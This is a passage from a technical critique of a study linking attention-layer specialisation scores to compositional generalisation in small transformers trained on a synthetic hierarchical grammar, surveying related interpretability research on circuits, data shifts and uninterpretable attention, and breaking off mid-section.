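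Liu's reading of changes in the score is also a problem. If a rise from 0.24 to 0.51 is a sign of abstraction, then a fall from 0.49 to 0.11 should be a sign that layer 1 relied on surface patterns, or lost track of the hierarchy when the frequencies changed, but Liu does not draw that conclusion. Liu also counts the nearly constant score of layer 5 in the masked model as evidence of hierarchical processing. Liu writes that the "elevated" specialisation on transfer shows representations robust to a change of distribution, but 0.51 is not elevated compared with 0.52. Robust representations would more naturally give a constant score, as in the masked model but not the causal model. If rising and constant scores both support the hypothesis, it isn't clear which result would have counted against it.

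Liu appears to have measured the same trained model on both tests. If so, the weights were identical and only the data can explain the change. This leaves open how the data caused it, but a rise in layer 0 doesn't require abstraction, because the network determines where that layer attends before it has computed any hidden symbol. Comparisons between datasets have misled researchers about depth before. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports that a difference in the kinds of token to predict can look like specialisation of early layers for a task.

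If Liu instead measured separately trained models, the seeds matter. Two runs might develop much the same heads in different layers, which would look like the exchange between layers 0 and 1.

### A specialisation score reported as performance

In the discussion, Liu supports the claim that location doesn't matter by writing that the two models "achieve comparable transfer performance (0.51)". But 0.51 is the specialisation score of layer 0 in the causal model and of layer 5 in the masked one, not an accuracy.

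Liu argues that two models organised in opposite ways perform equally well, so either organisation will do. This argument depends on the reported figure being an accuracy. Specialisation scores show only that the two models' highest-scoring layers have equal scores. The causal model might still do far better than the masked one on the transfer test, or both might fail it.

Even with accuracies, comparing the two models would need care, because the best attainable accuracy differs between their tasks. A token in the middle of the sequence is easier to fill in when its sibling is visible than to predict before its sibling has appeared. A fair comparison would measure each model's accuracy against the best attainable on its own task, and calculating that requires $v$, $m$ and the rules.

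(The sentence that introduces the contrast between the two models refers to two figures, and one of the references is broken. In the reference list, the original paper on the Random Hierarchy Model appears under another title. Neither slip affects the scores, but together with the appendix they are a reason not to put much weight on details that appear only once.)

### Three phases of training

Liu also followed the average specialisation of each model during training and divided the first 35,000 steps into three phases.

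| Steps | Average specialisation | What the model learns, according to Liu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | Rises quickly in both models | To reproduce training sequences |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | Stays level | To generalise in distribution |
| 15,000 to 35,000 | Falls from about 0.6 to 0.5 in the causal model, stays near 0.5 in the masked one | To generalise out of distribution |

The training phases don't seem to fit Liu's claim in the abstract that specialisation emerges progressively and correlates with generalisation. The score grows fastest while the models are memorising and stays level while they learn to handle new sequences of the familiar kind. In the last phase, when out-of-distribution generalisation is supposed to appear, the causal model's average score falls. Taken alone, these curves would link high specialisation more closely to memorisation than to compositional reasoning, but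 I don't think they support that conclusion either. Many properties of a network change quickly at the start of training, so similar timing is weak evidence that two of them are connected.

Liu attributes the falling average to the causal model consolidating its specialisation into layer 0 while the other layers lose theirs. This is possible, since an average can fall while one of its parts rises, but checking it would require a separate training curve for every layer. The gen-same scores are evidence against it, because layer 1 scores twice as high as layer 0.

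The learning-rate schedule could also have shaped the phases. According to the appendix, the learning rate rises steadily over the first 5 per cent of training and then declines, but it's unclear whether training lasted 200,000 steps or 35,000. If it lasted 200,000, the learning rate would have risen for the first 10,000 steps, a period that includes the rapid rise in specialisation and half of the level stretch after it. If it lasted 35,000, the learning rate would have started to decline by step 1,750.

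The curves also don't show whether the last phase is final. If training went on to 200,000 steps, they cover less than a fifth of it. In their arithmetic experiments, He and colleagues found that out-of-distribution generalisation could be temporary in six-layer models. With 256 functions in the training set, accuracy on unseen functions rose and then declined as training continued, so they had to stop early to get the models at their best. They attribute this to competition between memorising and generalising circuits. The task is different from Liu's, but a model of the same depth can evidently learn to generalise out of distribution and then lose that ability.

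### Two figures on different scales

The layer-by-layer scores and the training curves can't be on the same scale. In the masked model, the scores for the six layers average about 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the test, while the training curve for average specialisation is near 0.5.

The causal model has the same difficulty. Six layers with an average of 0.5 total 3.0. On gen-same, layers 0 and 1 account for 0.73 of that, leaving 2.27 for the other four, or about 0.57 each. If these figures are on a common scale, the average later layer would be more specialised than either of the layers Liu singles out.

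One explanation is that the layer scores are shares of a total. Six shares would average 0.167, which is close to the masked model's values. This is an inference, because Liu doesn't describe dividing the scores by a total. An average of 0.20 is also too high for exact shares. The scores in the training curve can't be shares, because their average falls, but the layer scores could still be shares if Liu processed the two figures differently.

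If the published values are shares, the value for layer 0 may have risen without any change in its raw score. Suppose the causal model's raw scores on gen-same total 1, with 0.24 in layer 0, 0.49 in layer 1 and 0.27 across the other four. Suppose also that on transfer layer 0 stays at 0.24, while layer 1 drops to 0.05 and the other four drop to 0.18. The new total is 0.47, so the share of layer 0 is 0.24/0.47, or 51 per cent, and the share of layer 1 is 0.05/0.47, or 11 per cent. These match the published values. The result that Liu presents as evidence of abstraction in layer 0 would then be due to a loss of specialisation in the other layers.

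Rescaling cannot explain everything, however. Dividing all the layers' scores by the same total leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged, but the ratio of layer 1 to layer 0 falls from about 2 on gen-same to about 0.2 on transfer. So at least one of the two layers attends differently on the two tests, though the published numbers don't determine which.

Alternatively, the training curve may follow each model's most specialised layer, and Liu may have mislabelled it as an average. Values near 0.5 would fit that explanation. But the causal model's decline from 0.6 to 0.5 would then mean that its most specialised layer became less specialised, which is hard to reconcile with consolidation into layer 0. Raw scores for every layer, test and training checkpoint would resolve the question.

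### Analyses that Liu announces but does not report

According to the abstract, principal component analysis and clustering of attention patterns revealed hierarchically organised representations in the specialised layers, but neither analysis appears in the results section. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that vectors with hundreds of dimensions can be plotted in two or three.

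The component analysis could have provided more direct evidence than the score, because activations can show whether a layer places synonyms such as xy and zx close together.

He and colleagues applied the method to the output of single attention heads and found pairs of numbers arranged in a circle of circles, ordered by their logarithms in modular arithmetic. That ordering is useful for the task because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. They report that in their two-layer model, the top two components account for about 40 per cent of the variance for one head and 20 per cent for another, so the plots leave out most of the variation. They acknowledge that they still don't understand the role of every component in the deeper models.

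### Liu's stated limitations

Liu acknowledges that the grammar is a simplified stand-in for natural language, the models are small, and scores for whole layers give only a coarse view of the computation. Liu suggests using activation patching, which replaces activations inside a network with those from another input, to find the detailed algorithms within the specialised layers.

The most important limitation is that the study doesn't establish causation. Liu writes that it shows correlations, and that only interventions could determine whether specialised layers cause compositional generalisation or whether both result from the same learning process. For example, researchers could alter a layer's specialisation directly and see whether the model still handles new combinations.

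Liu is much less cautious elsewhere in the discussion. One heading reads "Layer Specialization Enables Compositional Reasoning", and the text beneath it calls specialisation the critical requirement. Liu reports no intervention that would support either statement, and without accuracy figures readers cannot check even the correlation.

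## How a change of data moves the score

A specialisation score can change when the same trained model is measured on different data. Training fixes the weights, but the network computes its attention anew for each sequence, and the score averages over the sequences the experimenter supplies.

Take a bidirectional head on the eight-token tree. Suppose it gives a token's sibling a weight of 0.9 if the two form a common pair and 0.3 if they form a rare one, and spreads the rest evenly over the other six tokens. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs is common, the mean sibling weight is $w=0.3+0.6p$, and the reconstructed score is

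$$V=\frac29\left(w-\frac{1-w}{6}\right)^2.$$

| Common pairs in the data | Mean weight on the sibling | Mean weight on each other token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.097 | 0.023 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.037 | 0.123 |

From the first row to the last, the score rises more than fivefold.

The lower two rows resemble Liu's transfer condition, which moves skewed rule frequencies to another level of the grammar. If each bottom-level symbol has two rules, 80 per cent of sibling pairs are common ones under an 80 to 20 skew, compared with 50 per cent without it. Moving the skew to the bottom level would nearly double this head's score, and moving it away would halve it. The score for layer 0 in Liu's causal model rose by a factor of 2.1. The weights 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, so the similarity isn't proof of anything about Liu's model, but a rise of that size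 doesn't need an elaborate explanation.

Pair frequencies change even if only the rules at the top of the tree are skewed. In the example grammar, suppose each root symbol uses its first rule four times out of five and all other rules stay equally probable. The symbol G then makes up 38 per cent of the level-1 symbols instead of 33, and the pairs xy and zx become more common with it.

The transfer condition leaves every sequence possible and changes only the probabilities. A network with fixed weights produces the same attention pattern for a given input in every test, where the input includes any example sequences that precede the test sequence. So if a score differs between the training and transfer distributions, the whole difference comes from how often each input occurs, not from the model reorganising its attention in response to the shift. The difference could still be informative,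 since the inputs that became more common might be ones on which the model attends in an unusually structured way.

### What the attention of layer 0 can depend on

For layer 0 the possible explanations are narrower still. Liu's models use rotary position embeddings, which encode a position by rotating the query and key vectors through angles proportional to it. They also normalise each position's vector before attention, separately from the others. Let $e(x)$ be the normalised embedding of token $x$, and let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$. The quantity that determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, up to a constant factor, is

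$$q_i\cdot k_j=\big(R_iW_Q\,e(x_i)\big)\cdot\big(R_jW_K\,e(x_j)\big)=e(x_i)^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\,W_K\,e(x_j),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned matrices. This number, the attention logit, depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them. Each head in layer 0 is in effect a lookup table. With three tokens and eight positions, the table of a causal head has $3\times3\times8=72$ entries. The softmax then divides attention among all readable positions, so the final weight also depends on which other tokens compete for it.

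In the sequence x y x z y x z x from the example grammar, the pair yx appears at positions 2 and 3 and again at positions 5 and 6. The second pair is an expansion of I, whereas the first spans the end of G and the start of H. A layer-0 head computes the same logit for both. It can favour siblings over other neighbours only to the extent that the two groups differ in how often each token combination occurs. For example, xx, yz and zy never occur as siblings in this grammar, so a head with low logits for these combinations would give siblings somewhat more attention. How much more depends on how often each combination occurs in the data.

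A layer-0 logit also can't treat synonyms alike and still carry information about the hidden symbol. Consider a later token that attends to position 1. An expansion of G begins with x or z, and an expansion of H begins with y or x. If swapping G's two expansions leaves the logit unchanged, x and z must have equal logits. The same condition for H makes x and y equal. All three tokens then have the same logit, and the head no longer distinguishes G, H and I. (The total attention to both tokens of the pair has a little more freedom. With suitable logits it could separate G from the other two symbols, but not H from I.)

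These limits don't depend on rotary embeddings. If the model instead added a learned vector for each absolute position, a layer-0 logit could depend on where the two tokens are. It still couldn't depend on any hidden symbol the network had computed, because no earlier layer has combined information from different positions.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. The first attention layer attended broadly to the preceding brackets to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second used that depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. Attention in the second layer therefore responded to a hierarchical quantity that the network had computed.

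Layer 0's published score rose from 0.24 to 0.51, and Liu concludes that the layer extracts structure independently of surface statistics. If both values come from the same network, the derivation supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Attention in layer 0 can respond only to tokens, distances and competing tokens, so its raw score can change only if those surface statistics change. If the published values are shares of a total, the raw score may not even have risen. Layer 1 is the earliest layer whose attention could respond to computed hidden symbols, and its score fell.

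Layer 0 could still be important, because it also has a feed-forward network. Suppose a head always attends to the previous token. At position 2, the feed-forward network then receives information about both x and y and can output a vector that stands for G. It can output the same vector for zx, which would be hierarchical abstraction in the sense defined earlier. The attention pattern would be the same for every sequence, so measuring its response to a change of data would not detect this computation.

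Layer 0 can compute G and H, but it can't combine them into D. It could still recognise D by looking up whole blocks. Three heads could fetch the three preceding tokens, and the feed-forward network could learn which four-token blocks stand for D. The example grammar has only 24 such blocks for D, E and F together, but a grammar with $v=32$ and $m=8$ has 16,384. To compute G and H first and then apply the rule D → GH, the network has to bring together results from two positions, which requires attention in a later layer.

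### The generalization ridge

Like attention variance, the mutual information between a layer's output and the correct next token depends on the data. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) estimated it for each layer's output at the last position. In most of their fine-tuned language models, it rose to a peak in the upper-middle layers and then declined. They call the peak the generalization ridge and suggest that the layers after it increasingly memorise the training data.

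Their most detailed figures come from the 12-layer GPT-2 small on an artificial task. Each input lists nine terms of an arithmetic progression whose values wrap around at a fixed number $K$, each with a random noise number attached, and the model has to predict the tenth. In training, $K$ is 13. The out-of-distribution test uses other values between 5 and 25. To measure accuracy by layer, they took a prediction directly from each layer's output and skipped the rest of the network. With layers numbered from 0, as elsewhere here, the last five are:

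| Layer | Mutual information | Accuracy, $K=13$ | Accuracy, other $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.259 | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 0.294 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 9 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| 11 | 0.150 | 100.0% | 41.4% |

Layer 9 does best out of distribution, and the two layers after it improve on the familiar task but get worse on the others. The information estimate doesn't show where generalisation declines, because it is practically the same for layers 9 and 10 even though their out-of-distribution accuracy differs by 14 points.

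Strangely, layers 7 and 8 get about 40 per cent of the unfamiliar sequences right and almost none of the familiar ones. The design of the task may explain why. With $K=13$, which is prime, ten successive terms are all different, so the answer never appears in the input. With many other values of $K$, the progression soon repeats, and a model could find where the current term last occurred and copy the term that followed. If the test draws $K$ and the step size evenly, this rule gives the right answer for about 43 per cent of the out-of-distribution sequences and for none with $K=13$. Every layer in the table except layer 9 has an out-of-distribution accuracy within three points of that 43 per cent. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, which Chang, Deng and Chen don't test. If it is correct, most of the out-of-distribution accuracy comes from a shortcut that the new data permit,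 and only layer 9 goes beyond it.

In a second experiment, they froze the fine-tuned weights and multiplied each layer's update by an adjustable number,

$$z^{(n)}=z^{(n-1)}+\beta_n\,\mathrm{layer}_n\big(z^{(n-1)}\big),$$

where $z^{(n)}$ is the output of layer $n$. All the $\beta_n$ started at 1. They then trained only these numbers, once on sequences with $K=13$ and once on sequences with $K=17$. Averaged over five runs, training on $K=17$ gave the final layers less weight than training on $K=13$ did, so reliance moved towards the intermediate layers. The same happened on CLUTRR, a benchmark of questions about family relations, when the test stories required longer chains of relations than the training stories. An exception was LLaMA 3.1 8B on the arithmetic task, where the final layers received similar weights either way. Chang, Deng and Chen attribute this to the task being easy for so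 large a model.

These learned scales are more informative than attention statistics about what a layer contributes, because changing them changes the output. However, they show which adjustment would help on the new data, not which layers the unadjusted model relies on there. A lower weight also doesn't imply that the final layers had memorised anything, because a layer that had correctly learned to wrap values at 13 would interfere on sequences that wrap at 17. The shift from 13 to 17 changes the rule itself, while Liu's transfer condition changes only how often the rules apply.

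The score also depends on the model's depth. When Chang, Deng and Chen cut GPT-2 small to eight layers and fine-tuned it on CLUTRR, the peak disappeared, and with nine layers the peak was shallow. So there is no particular reason to expect a ridge in six-layer models such as Liu's.

Studies of image models also find that the best layer depends on the data. *Layer by layer, module by module* trained simple classifiers on the activations of each layer in pretrained vision transformers. Deeper layers often did worse than intermediate ones, mainly because the pretraining data differed from the new task's data.

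### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit is the part of a network's internal connections that accounts for a given behaviour. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much the circuit of a vision transformer changes when its input data change. They estimate how much each connection between components matters for the output on a given set of images. Two sets of images yield two lists of weights, $e_1$ and $e_2$, for the same network. Their Circuit Shift Score is a distance between the two lists, such as

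$$d(e_1,e_2)=1-\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert},$$

or a comparison of how the two lists rank the connections.

The score is meant to detect when a deployed model is losing accuracy on new, unlabelled images. Peng and colleagues report that the score's correlation with accuracy was on average 34.1 per cent better than that of existing label-free indicators. The evidence from PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, is weaker than it looks, because the nine out-of-distribution domains that *Inside-Out* counts are three styles that the experimenters split at random into three parts each.

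In this use of the score, a large internal change is a warning. Similarly, Sun's *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* associates generalisation with a circuit that stays consistent across inputs. Liu, however, takes a large change in layer 0 as a sign of abstraction.

Stability alone is easy to achieve, however. A head that always attends to the previous token is perfectly stable and useless for telling one hidden symbol from another. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, therefore combine two requirements. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between an image classifier's circuit for class $i$ in one domain and its circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, their Circuit Alignment Score is

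$$\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}.$$

The score is high if the circuit for each class survives the change of domain and different classes keep different circuits. Across 48 models on PACS, its rank correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on activation similarity. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the score recovers the true ranking of models, but the proof assumes that models with better accuracy have higher scores, which they support with experiments.

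Peng and colleagues' second measure, Dependency Depth Bias, compares how much a model relies on deep and on shallow layers. It is closer to Liu's claims about early and late layers, but it depends heavily on the choice of cut-off. For one variant, *Inside-Out* reports that the measure explains 75 per cent of the variation in out-of-distribution performance when the cut-off parameter is 0.3, and 43 per cent when it is 0.5. Another variant works best at 0.1.

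A different circuit doesn't necessarily mean a different computation, either. The closest parallel to Liu's shift in frequencies is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested five Pythia language models on a copying task in which the model must produce D after A B C D … A B C. The task stayed the same while the tokens came from four bands, from rare to common in the training text, or from a control sample. Three extractions per condition and model produced 75 circuits.

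The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this doesn't show that the models process rare and common tokens differently. The connections specific to one band also improved performance on the others, and in all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Repeated extractions within one band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such apparent differences between bands phantom specialization. To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did detect separate mechanisms. They did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component, so it could still exist there.

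Part of the variation comes from the extraction method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) compared image circuits found on standard ImageNet with circuits found on shifted versions of the same classes. Leaving out components that the method could not select reliably increased their overlap on most of the shifted datasets.

### Summaries that fit only the training data

A specialisation score reduces each head to a few average weights. Such a summary might describe a network well on familiar data but badly on unfamiliar data. Friedman and colleagues tested whether this happens with several other simplifications.

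Their bracket sequences had 20 types of bracket and nested at most ten deep. The full model predicted distant closing brackets almost perfectly in new arrangements and reached about 75 per cent on deeper nesting. They then simplified the model by keeping only the directions in which the second layer's queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still worked. Studying only the simplified model would therefore lead someone to underestimate how well the original generalises.

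The error can also be in the opposite direction. When the second layer instead attended only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

The principal component analysis that Liu announces but doesn't report would also depend on the data. Its main components, if calculated from training sequences, may miss what the model uses on transfer sequences. In a small example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network limited to the top two components of its representation still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature was no better than chance until at least four components were kept. The hidden symbols near the root of a tree are hard features in this sense, so a plot of two components could easily leave them out.

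### Controls for a change of data

The most direct control is to make the two datasets agree on the statistics that could explain the difference. In the worked example, one would calculate the sibling weight separately for common and rare pairs and combine the two with the same proportions in both conditions. The score would then be identical. For whole sequences, one can weight each test sequence $x$ by

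$$\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

which the grammar makes it possible to calculate exactly. Matching the full distributions would be pointless for the transfer condition, because it would turn the test back into the training distribution. The useful version matches the frequencies of tokens and token pairs and leaves the higher levels of the tree different.

If two datasets have the same token-pair frequencies at every pair of positions, their average layer-0 logits must also be equal. The layer-0 score could still change slightly, because attention weights also depend on competing tokens. A change in a later layer's score would be much more interesting, because token-pair frequencies could not explain it.

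Reweighting sharply reduces the effective sample size when the skew is strong. Suppose the test data use two bottom-level rules equally and the training data use them 80 to 20. A sequence with four common pairs then counts 256 times as much as one with four rare pairs, and 1,000 test sequences give only as much precision as about 290 unweighted ones. With eight rules whose training probabilities fall as $1/k^2$, the equivalent number is about five. It is better to generate new sequences that keep the training skew at the bottom level and add the new skew higher up. Weights are then needed only for the small differences that remain.

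Accuracy needs a separate control, because a score may change when the model starts to fail. The attainable accuracy also depends on the frequencies. In the example grammar, a perfect predictor gets 87.5 per cent of final tokens right when all rules are equally probable. It gets 95 per cent right if each level-1 symbol, at the bottom of the tree, uses its first rule four times out of five, and 90 per cent if each root symbol does so instead. A fair comparison would use models or training checkpoints that reach the same fraction of the attainable accuracy in each condition. Another option is to compare only sequences the model predicts correctly, but this selection changes the mixture of sequences, so the frequencies need matching again.

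Papers should report raw scores beside any shares, together with the mean weight for each tree relation. If the head in the worked example were the whole of layer 0, and layer 1 had a raw score of 0.05 on both the old and the new data, layer 1's share would still fall from 68 to 29 per cent.

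## Why a structured attention pattern need not reveal the computation

Even if a layer's specialisation score stays high after the two datasets are matched for token and pair frequencies, this doesn't show that the layer represents hidden symbols, because a head can attend in a tree-shaped pattern when the network has learned nothing about the grammar. A network can also process a hierarchy correctly while its attention looks completely unstructured.

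### Positions determine the tree relation

On a fixed tree with $s$ branches per symbol, positions $i$ and $j$ have their lowest common ancestor at the smallest height $r$ for which

$$\lceil i/s^r\rceil=\lceil j/s^r\rceil.$$

For positions 4 and 5 of the eight-token tree, the two sides of the formula are 2 and 3 at height 1, 1 and 2 at height 2, and 1 and 1 at height 3, so the two positions meet at the root. Because the formula doesn't include the tokens, a head can find every sibling from position alone and get the maximum score even in a network that has learned none of the rules. A head that found siblings by parsing the sequence would have the same attention pattern.

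Replacing any head's attention on each sequence with its average over all sequences gives a head that ignores the tokens but has the same score. The scores match because the reconstructed score uses only average weights, and on a fixed tree two positions have the same relation in every sequence. A high score of this kind is therefore no evidence that a head responds to content. Computing the variance within each sequence before averaging means the two scores need not be equal, but the positional sibling head still gets the maximum.

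*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* also notes that on a fixed tree, a network has to learn the rules but never has to parse, because the same positions always belong together.

### Trees of varying shape

In the varying-tree version of the Random Hierarchy Model with two levels of rules, five tokens can group as (1 2)(3 4 5) or as (1 2 3)(4 5). Positions 3 and 5 are siblings in the first grouping, but their only common ancestor in the second is the root.

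However, varying the trees isn't enough to fix the score. Suppose the two groupings are equally common. A head that attends evenly to each token's actual siblings scores 0.098. The best purely positional head pairs position 1 with 2 and position 4 with 5, which is correct under both groupings, and it is right half the time for position 3. It scores 0.068, which is 69 per cent as much.

A better comparison keeps the positions fixed and varies the tree. It measures the weight from position 5 to position 3 under each grouping, using sentences of the same length. The head that follows the tree gives a weight of 1/2 under the first grouping and 0 under the second, while a positional head gives the same weight under both. The comparison also works in a causal model, since position 5 comes after all the others.

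A non-zero difference would show that the head responds to content, but it might respond only to particular neighbouring tokens. These tokens are unreliable cues in the variant because its rules overlap. If $abc$ is a valid expansion, the pair $ab$ is also valid with probability $f$, the fraction of all possible pairs that the grammar uses. Parley sets $f$ to 1/4, so a head that only recognised valid pairs would often group tokens wrongly.

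Parley's experiments also suggest that fixed trees affect how a network divides computation among its layers. They compare models trained on a fixed tree, where every symbol expands into three, with models trained on varying trees. All the test sentences have the fixed shape, which occurs in only about one in 8,000 of the varying-tree training sentences. In a three-layer model trained on the fixed tree, each successive layer used one more level of the grammar to predict the last token. Models trained on varying trees represented the most abstract symbol from about the middle layer onwards and used the second half of their layers to refine the prediction.

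Part of this contrast may come from depth, because the varying-tree models had six or twelve layers. Parley could not get three-layer models to reach the best attainable loss on varying trees. Still, a finding from fixed trees about which layer composes, such as Liu's, may not carry over to data that require parsing. Parley read these results from activations and did not score attention, so they don't show how a specialisation score would behave on varying trees. Attention can follow varying structure, though. Parley cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) in which the attention patterns of trained language models resembled dynamic programming, which parsing algorithms use to build large units from smaller ones.

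### Uniform attention can process nested brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied the opposite case, in which a model solves a hierarchical task without tree-like attention. They call methods "myopic" if they examine one component at a time. Their task was a bounded Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets of $k$ types with a maximum nesting depth $D$. To choose a valid closing bracket, such as "]" after "[", a model needs to know the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. One would therefore expect a stack-like attention pattern, in which each closing bracket attends to the last unmatched opening bracket.

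Wen and colleagues asked which attention patterns are compatible with perfect prediction in a two-layer transformer. They assumed that the first layer's output $e(\cdot)$ at each position depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. Let $o$ be an opening bracket and $c$ its matching closing bracket. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The balance condition is

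$$\big(e(o)-e(c)\big)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,\big(e(r)-e(r')\big)=0,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the key and query matrices of the second layer. In words, the attention logits for $o$ and $c$ differ by the same amount whichever closing bracket attends to them. The ratio of the two attention weights is then also the same for $r$ and $r'$. This matters because a matched pair is irrelevant to what comes next, so its two contributions should cancel. If the ratio is constant, one choice of value vectors makes them cancel for every closing bracket.

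The condition is necessary because the same matched pair can be inserted into a prefix any number of times. If each copy leaves a small remainder in the attention output, the remainders add up. The network rescales the sum to a fixed length, so after enough copies the other brackets contribute almost nothing. Two prefixes with different unmatched brackets would then lead to the same prediction, which would be wrong for at least one of them. A model that predicts perfectly on prefixes of every length must therefore have no remainder.

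Uniform attention satisfies the condition trivially. All the logits are equal, so the left-hand side is zero. To see how such a model could choose the right bracket, consider "[" again. Let the value vector of "[" at depth 1 be $u$, the value vector of "(" at depth 2 be $w$, and that of its closing partner be $-w$. A special token at the start of the sequence has the value zero. The average over all six tokens is

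$$\tfrac16\,(0+u+w-w+w-w)=\tfrac16\,u,$$

and rescaling turns this into a vector in the direction of $u$, which identifies "[" as the unmatched bracket. If several brackets are still open, each contributes a different direction for its type and depth, and the feed-forward network picks out the deepest. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention and no position information can generate the language at any length.

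This is close to hierarchical abstraction as defined earlier, since the network treats every completed group of brackets alike, whatever it contains. But the network's attention has no structure except what the causal mask imposes.

The proof uses squared error instead of the usual training loss and assumes a particular form of normalisation. The necessity part requires every bracket to have a non-zero value vector after centring. The sufficiency part relies on a specially built six-layer feed-forward network. For models that are only nearly optimal, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version in which the remainder must shrink as the training sequences get longer.

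They also trained models, mainly two-layer transformers with one head, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most did not develop the stack-like pattern. On one test prefix, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of two training runs was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for pairs of random patterns. Models with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99 per cent accurate.

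However, accuracy on short sequences doesn't prove that these models learned the general algorithm. Their accuracy was far from optimal on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't identified the correct parsing algorithm. The patterns also varied much less in one experiment that enforced the theorem's assumption about the first layer. The average difference between runs was 0.24, although other choices of embedding or learning rate still changed the pattern. So the theorem provides stronger evidence than the trained models do that abstraction can occur with a low score.

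Wen and colleagues say interpretable attention may be infrequent, but they don't claim it never emerges. Friedman and colleagues, for example, found roughly the expected pattern in their two-layer bracket models. Wen and colleagues also say their results don't rule out a circuit-level understanding of a particular model. Their theory describes which solutions exist, without showing which ones training tends to find.

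### The grammar can be entirely in the feed-forward network

Positional attention can also be part of a hierarchical computation. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct a causal transformer whose attention weights depend only on position and the shape of the tree. The feed-forward network in each layer is a lookup table for the grammar's rules.

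The example grammar has only one tree shape, so the construction needs three transformer layers with one head each. It works as follows on the input x y x z y x z.

1. In layer 0, positions 2, 4 and 6 each gather their pair of tokens. The feed-forward network looks up xy, xz and yx and outputs G, H and I.
2. In layer 1, position 4 gathers G and H, and the feed-forward network looks up D.
3. The seven tokens have now been reduced to D, I and z. A further stack of feed-forward layers then works down the tree, as in the belief-propagation example, and arrives at x.

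By the theorem's formula, that final stack contains 22 feed-forward layers. None of them has an attention pattern to score.

The attention weights in this construction are the same for every sequence, and would be the same for any other grammar on this tree. Scrambling the lookup tables, so that xy no longer leads to G, makes the network lose its hidden symbols and its predictions fail, but it doesn't change the attention patterns or the specialisation score.

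The theorem shows that this solution exists, but training may not find it. The construction replaces softmax attention with fixed weights, though Nandakumar and colleagues explain that ordinary attention could approximate them using position embeddings. It also needs a separate head for each tree shape and requires all the rules of a given symbol to have the same length, which excludes the varying-tree variant. The theorem guarantees that the model gives almost no probability to impossible tokens, but not that it gives correct probabilities to the possible ones.

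### The size and direction of what a head reads

Even within attention, a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight and $v_j$ is the value vector. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The contributions then have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the second token has more than twice the influence of the first, although a score computed from $\alpha_{ij}$ alone would rank it lower.

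Computing the score from the length of $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ instead would correct the example above, but it wouldn't help with the uniform bracket model. The vectors $w$ and $-w$ are equally long, so the corrected pattern would show an opening bracket and its partner contributing equally. It wouldn't show the important fact that these contributions cancel, which is only visible in their sum.

A head's output may also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket sequences, and it reached over 96 per cent accuracy. Some of its heads had clear patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets. These patterns do not show how the network copies, because the residual stream at each position already contains the token to be copied, so the network can do the task without moving information between positions.

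Examining weight matrices instead of attention patterns has a similar limitation. Wen and colleagues consider setting some of the weights in a sufficiently large random transformer to zero. They prove that, very probably, two different choices of which weights to zero can closely approximate two different smaller transformers while leaving any chosen matrix exactly the same in both, so nobody could tell the two apart from that matrix alone.

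### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention during training

If structured attention is important, preventing it should do damage. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this by changing the training objective of BERT. They added a term for attention between grammatically related words:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

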